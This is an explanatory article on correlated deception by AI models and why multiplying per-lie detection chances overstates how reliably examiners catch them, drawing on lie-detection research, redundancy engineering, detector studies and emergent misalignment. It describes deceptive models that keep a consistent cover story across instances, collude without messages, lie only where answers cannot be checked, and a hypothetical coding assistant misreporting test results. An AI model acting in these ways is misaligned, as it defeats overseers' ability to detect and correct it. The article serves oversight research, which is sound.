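# Correlated deception across answers and instances of an AI model

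## Deceptive answers, model instances and the multiplied detection chance

Correlated deception is deception by an AI model in which one deceptive answer is more likely to succeed when others do. The answers may come from a single conversation or from separate copies of the model talking to different people. This correlation affects a common argument in AI safety that a model that deceives often must eventually be caught. The argument is that if an examiner has even a small chance of catching each lie, the chance that a hundred lies all go uncaught is tiny. This calculation multiplies together each lie's chance of going uncaught, which is valid only if the lies escape detection independently. Whether they do depends on how the model produces its answers and on which of its false answers count as lies.

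### One set of weights, many conversations

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Given a text, the software uses the weights to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It then samples one token, meaning that it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input gives the same or nearly the same answer. At higher temperatures the same question can get different answers on different tries.

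An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model. A company runs many instances at once, all from the same weights. In an April 2024 reply that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote that the model file never changes and every part of the service loads the same file, so he could see no way for the model's behaviour to drift. Two instances can therefore differ in the text they have received and in the random sampling of their output, but in little else.

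A fresh session contains nothing from other sessions. Anthropic's description of the character it was giving an earlier Claude included the statement that the model could not "remember, save, or learn from past conversations". Some later products carry notes between conversations by placing stored text in the new session's input, but an examiner who controls the input can leave the notes out.

A model's conduct is unlike a single person's because many instances run on the same weights. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, gives as one reason for strict honesty that Claude talks with a very large number of people at once. It also asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, and to treat its reply as a policy rather than an individual choice. It adds that errors can be duplicated across conversations. Lies can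 be duplicated too, because whatever in the weights makes a model deceive one user is also present in every other session.

### Lies, errors and misleading truths

Deception means causing false beliefs through statements or conduct that contradict what the model knows. The definition requires knowledge because language models also produce many falsehoods by mistake. A typical hallucination is a fluent, confident citation of an article that does not exist.

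It is hard to tell from an answer's wording what produced it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give the example of a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have lacked accurate information and produced a plausible sentence. It may have had access to mixed or negative evidence but agreed with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have had an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves. Shi and colleagues count all three as deception because they define deception by its effect on the recipient. An examiner who wants to know whether a model is hiding something needs a narrower definition, under which a model that lacks accurate information is wrong but not deceptive.

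*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a lie as a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly under ordinary prompting. This definition does not depend on a theory of machine belief. To apply it, the researchers put each question to a model at temperature 0, with no additional context for models that follow instructions, and kept only the questions it got right. Each model therefore had its own set of questions. When they then told GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to lie about the capital of France and it answered "New York City", ignorance could not explain the mistake. As a control, the researchers also wrote questions about invented facts and supplied the answers in the prompt, so that any departure from those answers was clearly a lie.

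Under this test, the model shows its knowledge in one conversation and lies in another. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also require the model to hold the contrary belief in the same context where it makes the false statement. They consider a model given extra training to claim that the sky is green. It is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training might instead have changed its belief, or taught it to make the claim by reflex, without any underlying belief.

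To obtain clearer cases, Cooney and colleagues trained models that state the hidden belief in their chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes the answer. One model translates a user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French with feminine endings because it has reasoned that the user is a woman. When the user asks whether the model thinks they are male or female, it again writes the belief in its reasoning, adds that it should deny the belief, and then does so in its answer. The researchers also surveyed seven families of models that others had built as test cases, and found only limited evidence that those models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

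Even a real lie may not be strategic. Smith and Chughtai (2025) describe the stick insect as a poor example of strategic deception, although its whole body is adapted to cause false beliefs in observers. They argue that calling a model's behaviour strategic requires reasoning about what the model would have done in other situations. A single answer cannot settle that, which is one reason for an examiner to look at many answers together.

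The working definition used by Pacchiardi and colleagues includes some cases in which nobody is deceived. For example, a user who asks a model to lie and gets a lie does not form a false belief. Anthropic classes such a reply as a performative assertion, which both parties know is not an expression of the speaker's own view, and does not treat it as dishonest.

The definition leaves out a case that is more troubling for an examiner, in which a model misleads using only true statements. Suppose a user asks whether a drug works. The model correctly replies that most patients in a trial improved, but doesn't mention that just as many improved on a placebo, which it also knows. The reply is not a lie, but it leaves the user with a belief that contradicts what the model knows. Anthropic explicitly says that Claude should avoid deceiving people through technically true statements or selective emphasis.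 Shi and colleagues call this kind of deception pragmatic distortion. They surveyed 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that all of them test outright fabrication, three touch on pragmatic distortion, and none focuses on it. Detection rates measured on plain false statements may therefore overstate how often deception in general is detected.

### The product bound

Let *p* be the detection chance, the probability that an examiner recognises a given deceptive answer as deceptive. Noticing that the answer is false is not enough, because the examiner may attribute the falsehood to hallucination. Cooney and colleagues observe that a single dangerous action can be hard to tell from a mistake that is unlikely to happen again.

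Repeating a question helps somewhat in telling a lie from an error. Research on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog divides the errors of reasoning models into a systematic part and an incoherent part, and finds that the incoherent part increasingly dominates as tasks get harder and the reasoning gets longer. A false answer that changes with every run is probably an incoherent error. If the answer stays the same, the examiner still has to determine whether it is a systematic error or a lie.

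One deceptive answer escapes with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose a model gives *n* deceptive answers, each with the same detection chance, and suppose that each escapes independently of the rest. The probability that all of them escape is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

This claim is the product bound. With *p* = 5% and *n* = 100, it gives a chance of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of missing every lie. An examiner who misses 19 out of 20 lies on average would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one of 100 lies.

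For small *p* the product is close to e^(−*np*), where *np* is the number of lies the examiner can expect to catch, five in this example. The chance that every lie escapes detection is at most δ when the number of deceptive answers *n* is at least ln δ / ln(1 − *p*). For δ = 1%, that means 90 answers when *p* is 5% and 459 when *p* is 1%.

The product bound is attractive because good lie detectors are hard to build. Two of the four detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did little or no better than chance on models trained to lie. If the bound holds, a weak detector becomes a strong one through repetition, and repetition is easy because a model in wide use answers questions all day. The bound also requires no knowledge of the model's goals or its reasons for lying, only a detection chance above zero and enough lies.

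Even if the bound's assumptions hold, false alarms limit the value of a single flag as evidence. If an examiner wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the same multiplication gives a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of at least one false alarm in a hundred honest answers. One flag in a hundred answers is therefore weak evidence against a model, and the examiner must either count the flags or have some way of confirming them. A better confirmation procedure would ease this practical difficulty, but not the problem with assuming independence. The same weights produce all hundred answers, and if the answers share a cause, the chance that every deceptive one escapes detection can be far greater than the product of the individual chances.

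### Questioning many copies

An examiner can at least stop one answer from influencing the next. Pacchiardi and colleagues did this when they followed up a suspected lie with a series of yes/no questions. After each reply, they reset the conversation to the point just after the lie before asking the next question. They said this was to minimise the correlation between the model's answers. Even with the reset, all the replies came from the same weights and followed the same original lie.

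Whole conversations can be kept apart in the same way. Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) suggested questioning many copies of the same model that cannot coordinate, and looking for inconsistencies. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind on interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model), wrote in a personal capacity. He listed this among promising methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs or its written reasoning. Others included having another model read the chain of thought for suspicious intent, and building honeypots, which are situations that tempt a model into revealing what it intends.

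The reasoning resembles that of a detective who interviews suspects in separate rooms. Two contradictory answers cannot both be true, so an examiner who finds a contradiction knows that something is wrong even without knowing the truth. Honest copies can draw on the same facts, but copies that invent a detail must all invent the same one to stay consistent, without seeing the other sessions. In some respects the examiner is better placed than the detective, because the examiner can open as many sessions as the budget allows, decide exactly what each one contains, and restart any of them.

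Nanda did not claim that this would give high reliability. He expected no current line of research to yield highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems, and recommended a portfolio of imperfect defences instead. He tentatively suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome as a rough idea of high reliability. Catching a lie is not the same as stopping a catastrophe, but the figure is useful for comparison. If the product bound held, an examiner with a 5% chance of detecting each lie would have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one in 135. Examiners could then catch liars with high reliability just by checking enough answers, and it would be hard to explain why anyone still regards deception as a difficult problem.

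Copies of a model can agree for more than one reason. Gradient Institute, a research organisation that has examined systems of many similar AI agents, warns that when such agents all fail together, an observer may mistake the result for real agreement, because they all give the same confident answer and none raises an alarm. When the answers are deceptive, the agreement can come from a deceptive disposition, a lasting tendency in the weights that makes deception more likely in many answers at once. Cooney and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require a model to be aware of its goal across many contexts, since otherwise it could not keep up a coherent strategy from one session to another. Agreement can also come from a cover story, a false account built to fit both the facts an examiner can check and the model's other answers, so that each lie makes the next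 more believable. A third source is collusion, in which instances act together against the examiner's purpose. Instances can collude without exchanging messages, so keeping them in separate sessions does not rule it out.

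## What independence requires, and what a shared cause does to the product

An examiner can calculate how much a shared cause weakens the product bound without knowing whether that cause is a disposition, a cover story or collusion, because the calculation uses only the probabilities that lies go undetected.

### The chain rule

Let *E*₁ be the event that the first deceptive answer escapes detection, *E*₂ the event that the second does, and so on. The probability that all *n* escape is

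P(*E*₁) × P(*E*₂ | *E*₁) × P(*E*₃ | *E*₁ and *E*₂) × … × P(*E*ₙ | all earlier escapes),

where the vertical bar means "given that". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any events at all. Every factor after the first is the chance that one more lie escapes, given that all the lies before it have escaped. The product bound puts the unconditional chance, 1 − *p*, in place of each factor. That is valid only if earlier escapes carry no information about later ones. An examiner whom a model has fooled 99 times would have to give its hundredth lie exactly the same chance as its first.

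Checking answers two at a time does not show that they are independent as a group. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and one lie escapes detection if the first coin lands heads, another if the second lands heads, and a third if the coins match. Each lie has a one-half chance of escaping, and any two escapes are independent, so the product rule gives a one-eighth chance that all three escape. The true chance is one quarter, because all three escape whenever both coins land heads.

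Keeping the sessions separate provides part of what the product bound needs. If the weights, the questions and the examiner's method are fixed, the remaining randomness comes from sampling tokens, which each session does separately. If the examiner also judges each answer by itself, the escapes are conditionally independent, meaning independent given those fixed facts. For a particular model, (1 − *p*)^*n* is then correct if *p* is that model's own detection chance. The examiner rarely knows this number and usually has an average over other models, such as those that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie. Putting an average into the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

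### The bound that needs no assumption

If the examiner assumes nothing about how the escapes are related, the bound is much weaker. All hundred lies escape only if each one does, so the probability that all escape is at most the smallest individual escape probability. If each lie has a 5% chance of being detected, this upper bound is 95%.

This figure cannot be lowered, because some arrangements reach it. For example, a detector might depend on a signal inside the model that is readable in 5% of investigations, exposing every lie, and unreadable in the other 95%, exposing none. Each lie then has a 5% chance of detection, but the chance that every lie escapes is 95% whether the model tells one or a hundred.

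In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper limits on the chance that an AI agent breaks a security rule, whatever the correlations between the uncertain facts involved. In one of their examples, a classifier gives a 45% chance that one message contains confidential information and a 25% chance that another does. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one does would be about 59%. Without that assumption, it could be as high as 70%, so a cautious monitor has to use that figure. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that methods which assume independence can severely underestimate the risk when an agent chains many actions.

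Their method still needs trustworthy probabilities for the individual facts, and they assume that an attacker cannot influence how often the tools fail. The 95% bound has the same requirement. If a model can tell which of its answers the examiner can check, and lies only in the others, its chance of being caught is below 5% from the start.

### When detection chances vary between deceivers

Suppose that some deceptive models are easier to catch than others. The examiner doesn't know which kind is present, so the chance that all *n* lies escape is the average of (1 − *p*)^*n* over the possible deceivers. Jensen's inequality, a general result about curves that bend upwards, states that the average height of such a curve is never less than its height at the average point. For two or more lies, (1 − *p*)^*n* bends upwards as *p* changes, and so

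average of (1 − *p*)^*n* ≥ (1 − average *p*)^*n*.

The product calculated from an average detection chance *p* equals the escape chance only if every deceiver has the same detection chance. Otherwise the product is smaller, so it gives only a lower limit on the escape chance, and an examiner who wants reassurance needs an upper limit.

Variation in detection chances causes this problem only when a deceiver's answers share it. Suppose half of the deceivers have a detection chance of zero for every lie and the other half have 10%, for an average of 5%. About 50% of deceivers then tell a hundred lies undetected. If instead each deceiver tells fifty lies of each kind, the escape chance is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, slightly below the 0.6% that the product bound gives for a uniform 5%. Differences between questions therefore do not help a deceiver who cannot choose which questions to lie about.

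A much smaller group of capable deceivers is enough to spoil the bound. Suppose the examiner can never catch one deceiver in twenty, and catches each lie from the others with probability 5.26%, which keeps the average at 5%. The chance that all hundred lies escape is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9474^100 ≈ 5.4%.

That is about nine times the figure from the product bound, and nearly all of it comes from the deceivers that the examiner cannot catch. Asking more questions barely helps, since the chance of escape is still 5% after a thousand lies.

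The bound also fails when every deceiver is catchable in principle. A Beta distribution is a standard way of spreading a probability between 0 and 1. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(0.5, 9.5) has an average of 5%, with many deceivers close to zero and a long tail of clumsy ones. About a third of the deceivers have a detection chance below 1%. Averaging (1 − *p*)^*n* over this distribution gives a simple product:

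(9.5/10) × (10.5/11) × (11.5/12) × … , with *n* factors.

These factors are the conditional probabilities in the chain rule. The first lie has a 95% chance of going undetected. That chance rises to 97.5% after ten lies have gone undetected, and to 99.5% after a hundred. Multiplying the first hundred factors gives about 29%, almost fifty times the figure under independence.

After *k* escapes, the chance of catching the next lie is 0.5/(10 + *k*), which shrinks as *k* grows. Over *n* lies, these chances add up to roughly half the natural logarithm of *n*, plus a constant, so the chance that all *n* lies escape falls in proportion to *n*^(−1/2) rather than exponentially. Halving it takes about four times as many lies. Reducing it to 1% takes about 92,500 lies, compared with 90 if the detection chance were 5% for every deceiver.

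### Common shocks

The example with one uncatchable deceiver in twenty belongs to a family of models that engineers use for equipment with backup parts. In a common-shock model, a single event with probability *g* makes every safeguard fail together. If the event does not occur, the safeguards fail independently. Applied to lies, this gives

P(all *n* escape) = *g* + (1 − *g*)*q*^*n*,

where *q* is the chance that a single lie escapes when there is no shock. As *n* grows, the second term vanishes and *g* remains. It is a floor that no number of answers can lower. The shock can be a lasting property of the model, such as a way of lying that leaves no trace the detector responds to. It can also be a passing one, such as a fault in the examiner's equipment that lasts the whole day.

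*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. An auditor built on the same family of models as the system it examines may miss a fault for the same reason that the system made it. If two parties each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% of faults get past both. If shared components cause more than 1% of faults to get past every auditor from the same family, one independent auditor is better than any number of those auditors. These results follow from the model the paper adopts, and the paper did not measure any auditors.

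A floor on the escape rate is hard to see in a short test. When each deceiver tells only ten lies, the product bound predicts that 59.9% of deceivers will escape, compared with 60.3% if one deceiver in twenty is uncatchable. An examiner would have to test tens of thousands of deceivers to tell these results apart, but by the hundredth lie the two escape rates differ by a factor of nine.

### Correlation and effective sample size

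A natural remedy is to measure the correlation between answers and correct for it. Let *r* be the correlation between detecting one lie and detecting another, where 0 means that detecting one leaves the chance of detecting the other unchanged and 1 means that the examiner always catches both or neither. If escapes are independent for any given deceiver, *r* is the variance of *p* across deceivers divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average detection chance. For the Beta distribution above, *r* is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), or 1/11, which is weak by most standards. With one uncatchable deceiver in twenty, it is 1/361, too small for most tests to detect.

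Survey statisticians use such a correlation to compute an effective sample size,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula gives the number of independent answers that would estimate an average rate as precisely as *n* correlated ones. For a hundred answers and *r* = 1/11, the result is 10. With the same *r*, the result never exceeds 11, however large *n* becomes. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which depends only on pairs of answers.

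The chance that a hundred lies all escape depends on much more than the correlation between pairs, so putting the effective sample size into the product bound gives the wrong answer. For the Beta distribution, the effective sample size is 10, and the product overestimates the chance as 0.95^10, or about 60%, when the true figure is 29%. With one uncatchable deceiver in twenty, the effective sample size is about 78, and the product underestimates the chance as 1.8%, when the true figure is 5.4%.

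The table compares five ways of spreading the detection chance across deceivers. The average chance is 5% in all five, and the last three also have the same correlation.

| Detection chance for each lie | Correlation | All escape, 10 lies | All escape, 100 lies | All escape, 1,000 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every deceiver | 0 | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 0 for 1 deceiver in 20, 5.26% for the rest | 1/361 | 60% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
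| 100% for 1 deceiver in 210, 4.5% for the rest | 1/11 | 63% | 0.95% | practically 0 |
| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 1/11 | 69% | 29% | 9.6% |
| 0 for 63% of deceivers, 13.6% for the rest | 1/11 | 72% | 63% | 63% |

An examiner who knows only that the average detection chance is 5% and the correlation is 1/11 therefore cannot tell whether a hundred lies would all escape 1% of the time or 63% of the time. The answer depends on how many deceivers have a detection chance very close to zero, which the average and correlation do not determine.

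Ghanem and Al-Bander found the same ambiguity when they tried to work out a floor from a published result. In that result, a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. If each judge misses 10% of faults, the common-shock model then gives a floor of 4.6%. A Beta distribution with the same average and correlation gives identical results for one judge and for two, but has no floor. For nine judges, it predicts that 0.94% of faults escape everyone, while the common-shock model predicts 4.64%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat 4.6% as the highest floor consistent with the data. They add that only panels of three or more can show which model is right. For lies, this means that an examiner has to record how often whole runs of answers escape detection, because the correlation between pairs can't show whether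 there is a floor.

### Inference from a clean record

The factors in the Beta example rise because survival is evidence that a deceiver is hard to catch. Clumsy deceivers are caught early, and those that remain after a hundred lies are mostly ones the examiner had little chance of catching. The average detection chance among survivors therefore falls from 5% to under 0.5%. When one deceiver in twenty is uncatchable, such deceivers make up 92% of those still undetected after a hundred lies.

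In practice the examiner also doesn't know whether the model is deceptive at all. Suppose the model is equally likely to be honest or deceptive before questioning, a deceptive model would lie in all of the next hundred answers, and the examiner never flags an honest answer. The examiner then flags none of the hundred. If every deceiver had a 5% chance of detection per answer, the probability that the model is deceptive would fall from 50% to 0.6%. If one deceiver in twenty could never be caught, it would fall to about 5%, and another 900 unflagged answers would lower it only to 4.8%. With the Beta distribution, it would fall to about 23% after the first hundred answers.

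A clean record is therefore evidence of honesty in all three cases, because honest models produce one more reliably than deceivers as a group, even though a very good deceiver would also leave no trace. But the probability of one kind of deception can rise even as the total probability of deception falls. In the one-in-twenty example, the probability that the model is an uncatchable deceiver almost doubles, from 2.5% to 4.7%. Clumsy deception was the most likely danger before the test, but a clean record makes it so much less likely that nearly all the remaining risk is of adept deception.

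In these calculations, *n* is the number of lies, not the number of answers. A model that answers honestly a hundred times and plans to lie in the next answer has not yet taken any risk of being caught. An honest model would have the same clean record after a hundred answers, so the record can't be used to tell the two apart.

### Correlation that favours the examiner

Correlation can also make a deceiver more likely to be caught. Suppose a model tells twenty lies, each with a 5% chance of detection, and the examiner's checks happen to always catch exactly one of them. The product bound gives a 36% chance that all twenty escape, but the true chance is zero. The correlation between any two detections is only −1/19.

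Differences in skill among deceivers cannot by themselves make detections negatively correlated. If the examiner judges each answer separately, and each deceiver has a fixed chance of detection that applies to all its lies, the correlation between detections is zero or positive. It can be negative only if the chance of catching one lie depends on what the other answers contain. Comparing answers creates this dependence, because two lies that would each pass alone can contradict each other, as when one copy of a model says a meeting is in the morning and another says it is in the evening.

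This means some of the later factors in the chain rule fall below 95%. Every lie that gets through adds a claim that later lies must agree with. The number of possible comparisons also grows faster than the number of answers; a hundred answers form 4,950 pairs. But the comparisons are no more independent than the answers are, and a deceiver that invents the same morning meeting in every session avoids thousands of possible contradictions at once. Multiplying the probabilities is safer when the examiner supplies the randomness, for example by secretly drawing lots to decide which claims to verify in full.

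### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago and tested the independence assumption directly. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If the programs fail independently, the chance that several fail on the same input is the product of their small individual failure rates.

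*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program was the part of an anti-missile system that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more random inputs and compared every output with that of a trusted reference program.

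Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only about 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when the individual failure rates would predict about 126 if failures were independent. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, when independence would predict fewer than one of the million inputs, according to Knight and Leveson's counts. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

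Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program written in California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how this can happen without any contact between programmers. They assume that programs are sampled at random from a population of independently designed ones. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of such programs that fail on input *x*. For a fixed input, two randomly chosen programs both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Over all inputs, the chance of a double failure is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. Whenever some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive,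 and double failures are more likely than they would be if the programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee use the term "intensity of coincident errors" for the function that describes how programmers' mistakes coincide.

For example, suppose that 99% of inputs never cause a failure and that each program fails on 7% of the remaining inputs. The average failure rate is 0.07%, close to the rate Knight and Leveson observed. Two programs fail together a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

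This is the same inequality as the one for deceivers, with hard inputs replacing adept deceivers. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller showed that the choice of input and the choice of program play symmetric roles in the model. The argument therefore covers one liar who gives many answers as well as many programs that receive one input. They also found that programs are less likely to fail together when they are developed using deliberately different methods.

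Knight and Leveson's analysis of the mistakes supports the idea of shared difficulty. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. But a shared mistake does not always cause shared failures. Four programs wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Each failed between 71 and 206 times because of this mistake, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. An examiner who knows that answers have a common cause therefore still doesn't know how strongly they are correlated.

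About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may be partly responsible. If tests and compilers tend to remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer, the mistakes that remain will disproportionately be shared ones. Similarly, if an examiner screens models for dishonesty and fixes or discards the ones that fail, the dishonesty that remains could disproportionately be the kind that models share. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they studied, and the programs were short, at most about a thousand lines.

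Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. The study used 23 models in five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was a single geometry error. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them, and the two can differ.

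Using different tools gave limited protection. Ron and colleagues could compare failures in 158 pairs of programs from different tools, and in 87 pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. These failures were errors rather than deception, so the result shows only that AI systems from different developers can make the same errors.

Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group failed on 419. This pattern closely resembles the effect of a common shock, since voting removes errors peculiar to one program but not those that the majority share.

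### Detectors that miss the same texts

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) provides a test closer to the examiner's problem, because it measures how detectors fail. To estimate how much of the web contains AI-written text, the study combined two detectors that work in different ways. One is a version of a language model that Pangram trained on labelled examples. The other, Binoculars, needs no labelled examples and measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. The statistical model that combines them assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent once the true origin of a page is fixed.

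The independence assumption held almost perfectly for false alarms. Visokay and colleagues ran both detectors on 1.77 million English pages collected before 2022, when there was hardly any AI-written text on the web, and counted every flag as a mistake. There were 5,278 pages that both detectors flagged, compared with 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. The correlation between their false alarms was −0.002.

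Misses were different, with a correlation between the two detectors of 0.27 on one standard collection of AI-written texts and 0.18 on a collection of texts that people had written together with AI. Each detector missed about 28% of the texts in the standard collection. If the misses were independent, about 8% of the texts would be missed by both, but a correlation of 0.27 raises that to about 13%. Some texts are evidently hard for either method to recognise, much as some radar readings were hard for every programmer.

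Visokay and colleagues also tested Pangram's commercial detector. Its misses correlated with those of Pangram's open model at 0.43 on the standard collection and 0.56 on the co-written texts. It missed 36% of the texts that the open model missed, but only 4% of those the open model caught. The researchers left the commercial detector out of their estimate because treating it as independent would have counted the same evidence twice.

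The product bound multiplies miss probabilities, so an examiner needs to know how correlated the misses are. This is harder to measure than the correlation between false alarms, because honest text is plentiful, while measuring misses requires examples that are known to be deceptive and resemble the deception the examiner fears. Someone who tested two lie detectors only on honest answers could find no correlation between their false alarms and wrongly conclude that their miss probabilities can be multiplied.

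Even false alarms were independent only across different detectors judging the same page. When a single detector judged many pages, its false alarms clustered within websites, probably because it reacted to a site's template and not to the text. Similarly, if an examiner runs one detector on many answers from one model, and the detector misjudges something about how that model writes, the error can recur in every answer.

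## One disposition behind many answers

Lies can recur across a model's answers, just as a detector's errors do. A deceptive disposition is a lasting tendency in the weights to deceive. How strongly it correlates the model's answers depends on how much of the lying comes from the weights, how much from the text the model has received, and how much from chance.

### Weights, context and sampling

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The weights hold this rule, so every instance has it. The rule is triggered only if the name appears in the context, which is all the text the model has received in a session. Sampling then determines which wrong answer the model gives, and may occasionally produce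 a right one. An examiner who never uses the name could read any number of honest answers without learning anything about the rule.

If several fresh sessions receive the same prompt, their answers are independent given the weights and that prompt, but they are correlated for an examiner who doesn't know what disposition the weights produce. Suppose half of all models lie in response to a certain prompt 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. Before seeing any answer, the examiner should expect a lie with probability 50%. After one lie, the model is probably one that lies 90% of the time, and the probability of a lie in the next session rises to 82%. It rises because the first answer is evidence about the weights both sessions share, not because the first session influenced the second. The correlation between two answers in this example is 0.64.

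At temperature 0, running the same prompt a hundred times produces the same answer each time, so the examiner has to change the prompt to learn more.

Within a single conversation, each answer becomes part of the input for the next, so the context explains more of the correlation between answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that their lie detector's score correlated strongly with the chance that the model would lie again in its following answers, at 0.84 to 0.96 for different sets of follow-up questions. When a model had lied once but was not going to lie again, the detector could miss the lie. They concluded that it detected a latent intention or disposition to lie. But the conversations contained the original lie, and often an instruction to tell it, so the result mostly concerns a tendency created by the context. It doesn't show that the same model would lie in a fresh session.

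### Habits and plans

A disposition need not involve a plan. Suppose a hypothetical coding assistant habitually overstates its test results. An examiner gives three instances the same log, which shows that 41 of 50 tests passed, and asks each for a summary. One writes that every test passed, another that 48 passed, and the third that there were a couple of minor failures. All three have read the log, so all three are lying, and they lie because of the same tendency in the weights. But nothing makes their figures agree, so the examiner could catch them by comparing the summaries. The same model might well answer correctly that nine tests failed if asked directly for the number.

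A coordinated policy is a rule for choosing answers that support one another. Under such a policy, each instance might describe the nine failing tests as "skipped" and report that the other 41 passed. The summaries would then agree with one another and with the count of passes in the log.

Smith and colleagues make a related distinction between conditioned deception, which is a learned response to a cue, and complex deception, in which the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's beliefs. Their example of conditioned deception is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that suggests a conditioned response. An examiner could run a similar test on the coding assistant by mentioning that a colleague has already read the log. A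 model that lies in order to be believed would then have a reason to change its summary, whereas one that lies out of habit would probably repeat it.

The difference affects how to calculate the chance that every lie goes undetected. If a model has only a habit of lying, and the examiner judges each answer separately, the examiner can multiply together that model's chances of escaping detection on each lie. But a habit produces lies of one kind, so the chances of detection may all be low together, as when a detector that overlooks overstatement does so in a hundred answers.

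### How far one cause spreads

The best evidence that a single change in the weights can affect many unrelated answers comes from work on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Although the training data contained only coding examples, the model then gave malicious answers to questions on other subjects, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks rose from zero to about 20%, so most answers were unaffected.

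Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. They trained three models on each dataset, using different random seeds, and tested them on 44 prompts. Training on incorrect advice about any of the subjects led to similar levels of broad misalignment, but training on correct advice did not.

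*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) gives more recent figures for three fine-tuned copies of a small open model. One was trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. Each copy answered 168 prompts from outside its training subject eight times, giving 1,344 answers per copy. An AI judge marked 26.8% of the medical model's answers as misaligned, 34.5% of the finance model's and 27.3% of the sports model's. The judge marked an answer as misaligned only if it was both coherent and badly misaligned, so the rest include some muddled or mildly bad answers as well as good ones.

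We can learn little from a pooled rate like this about how the answers are correlated. The medical model's 360 misaligned answers could have come from 45 prompts that produced one every time, or from all 168 prompts at a rate of about two in eight. If they came from only 45 prompts, an examiner who happened to ask about other things would see no misaligned answers, whereas if they were spread across all 168, almost any run of twenty questions would produce at least one.

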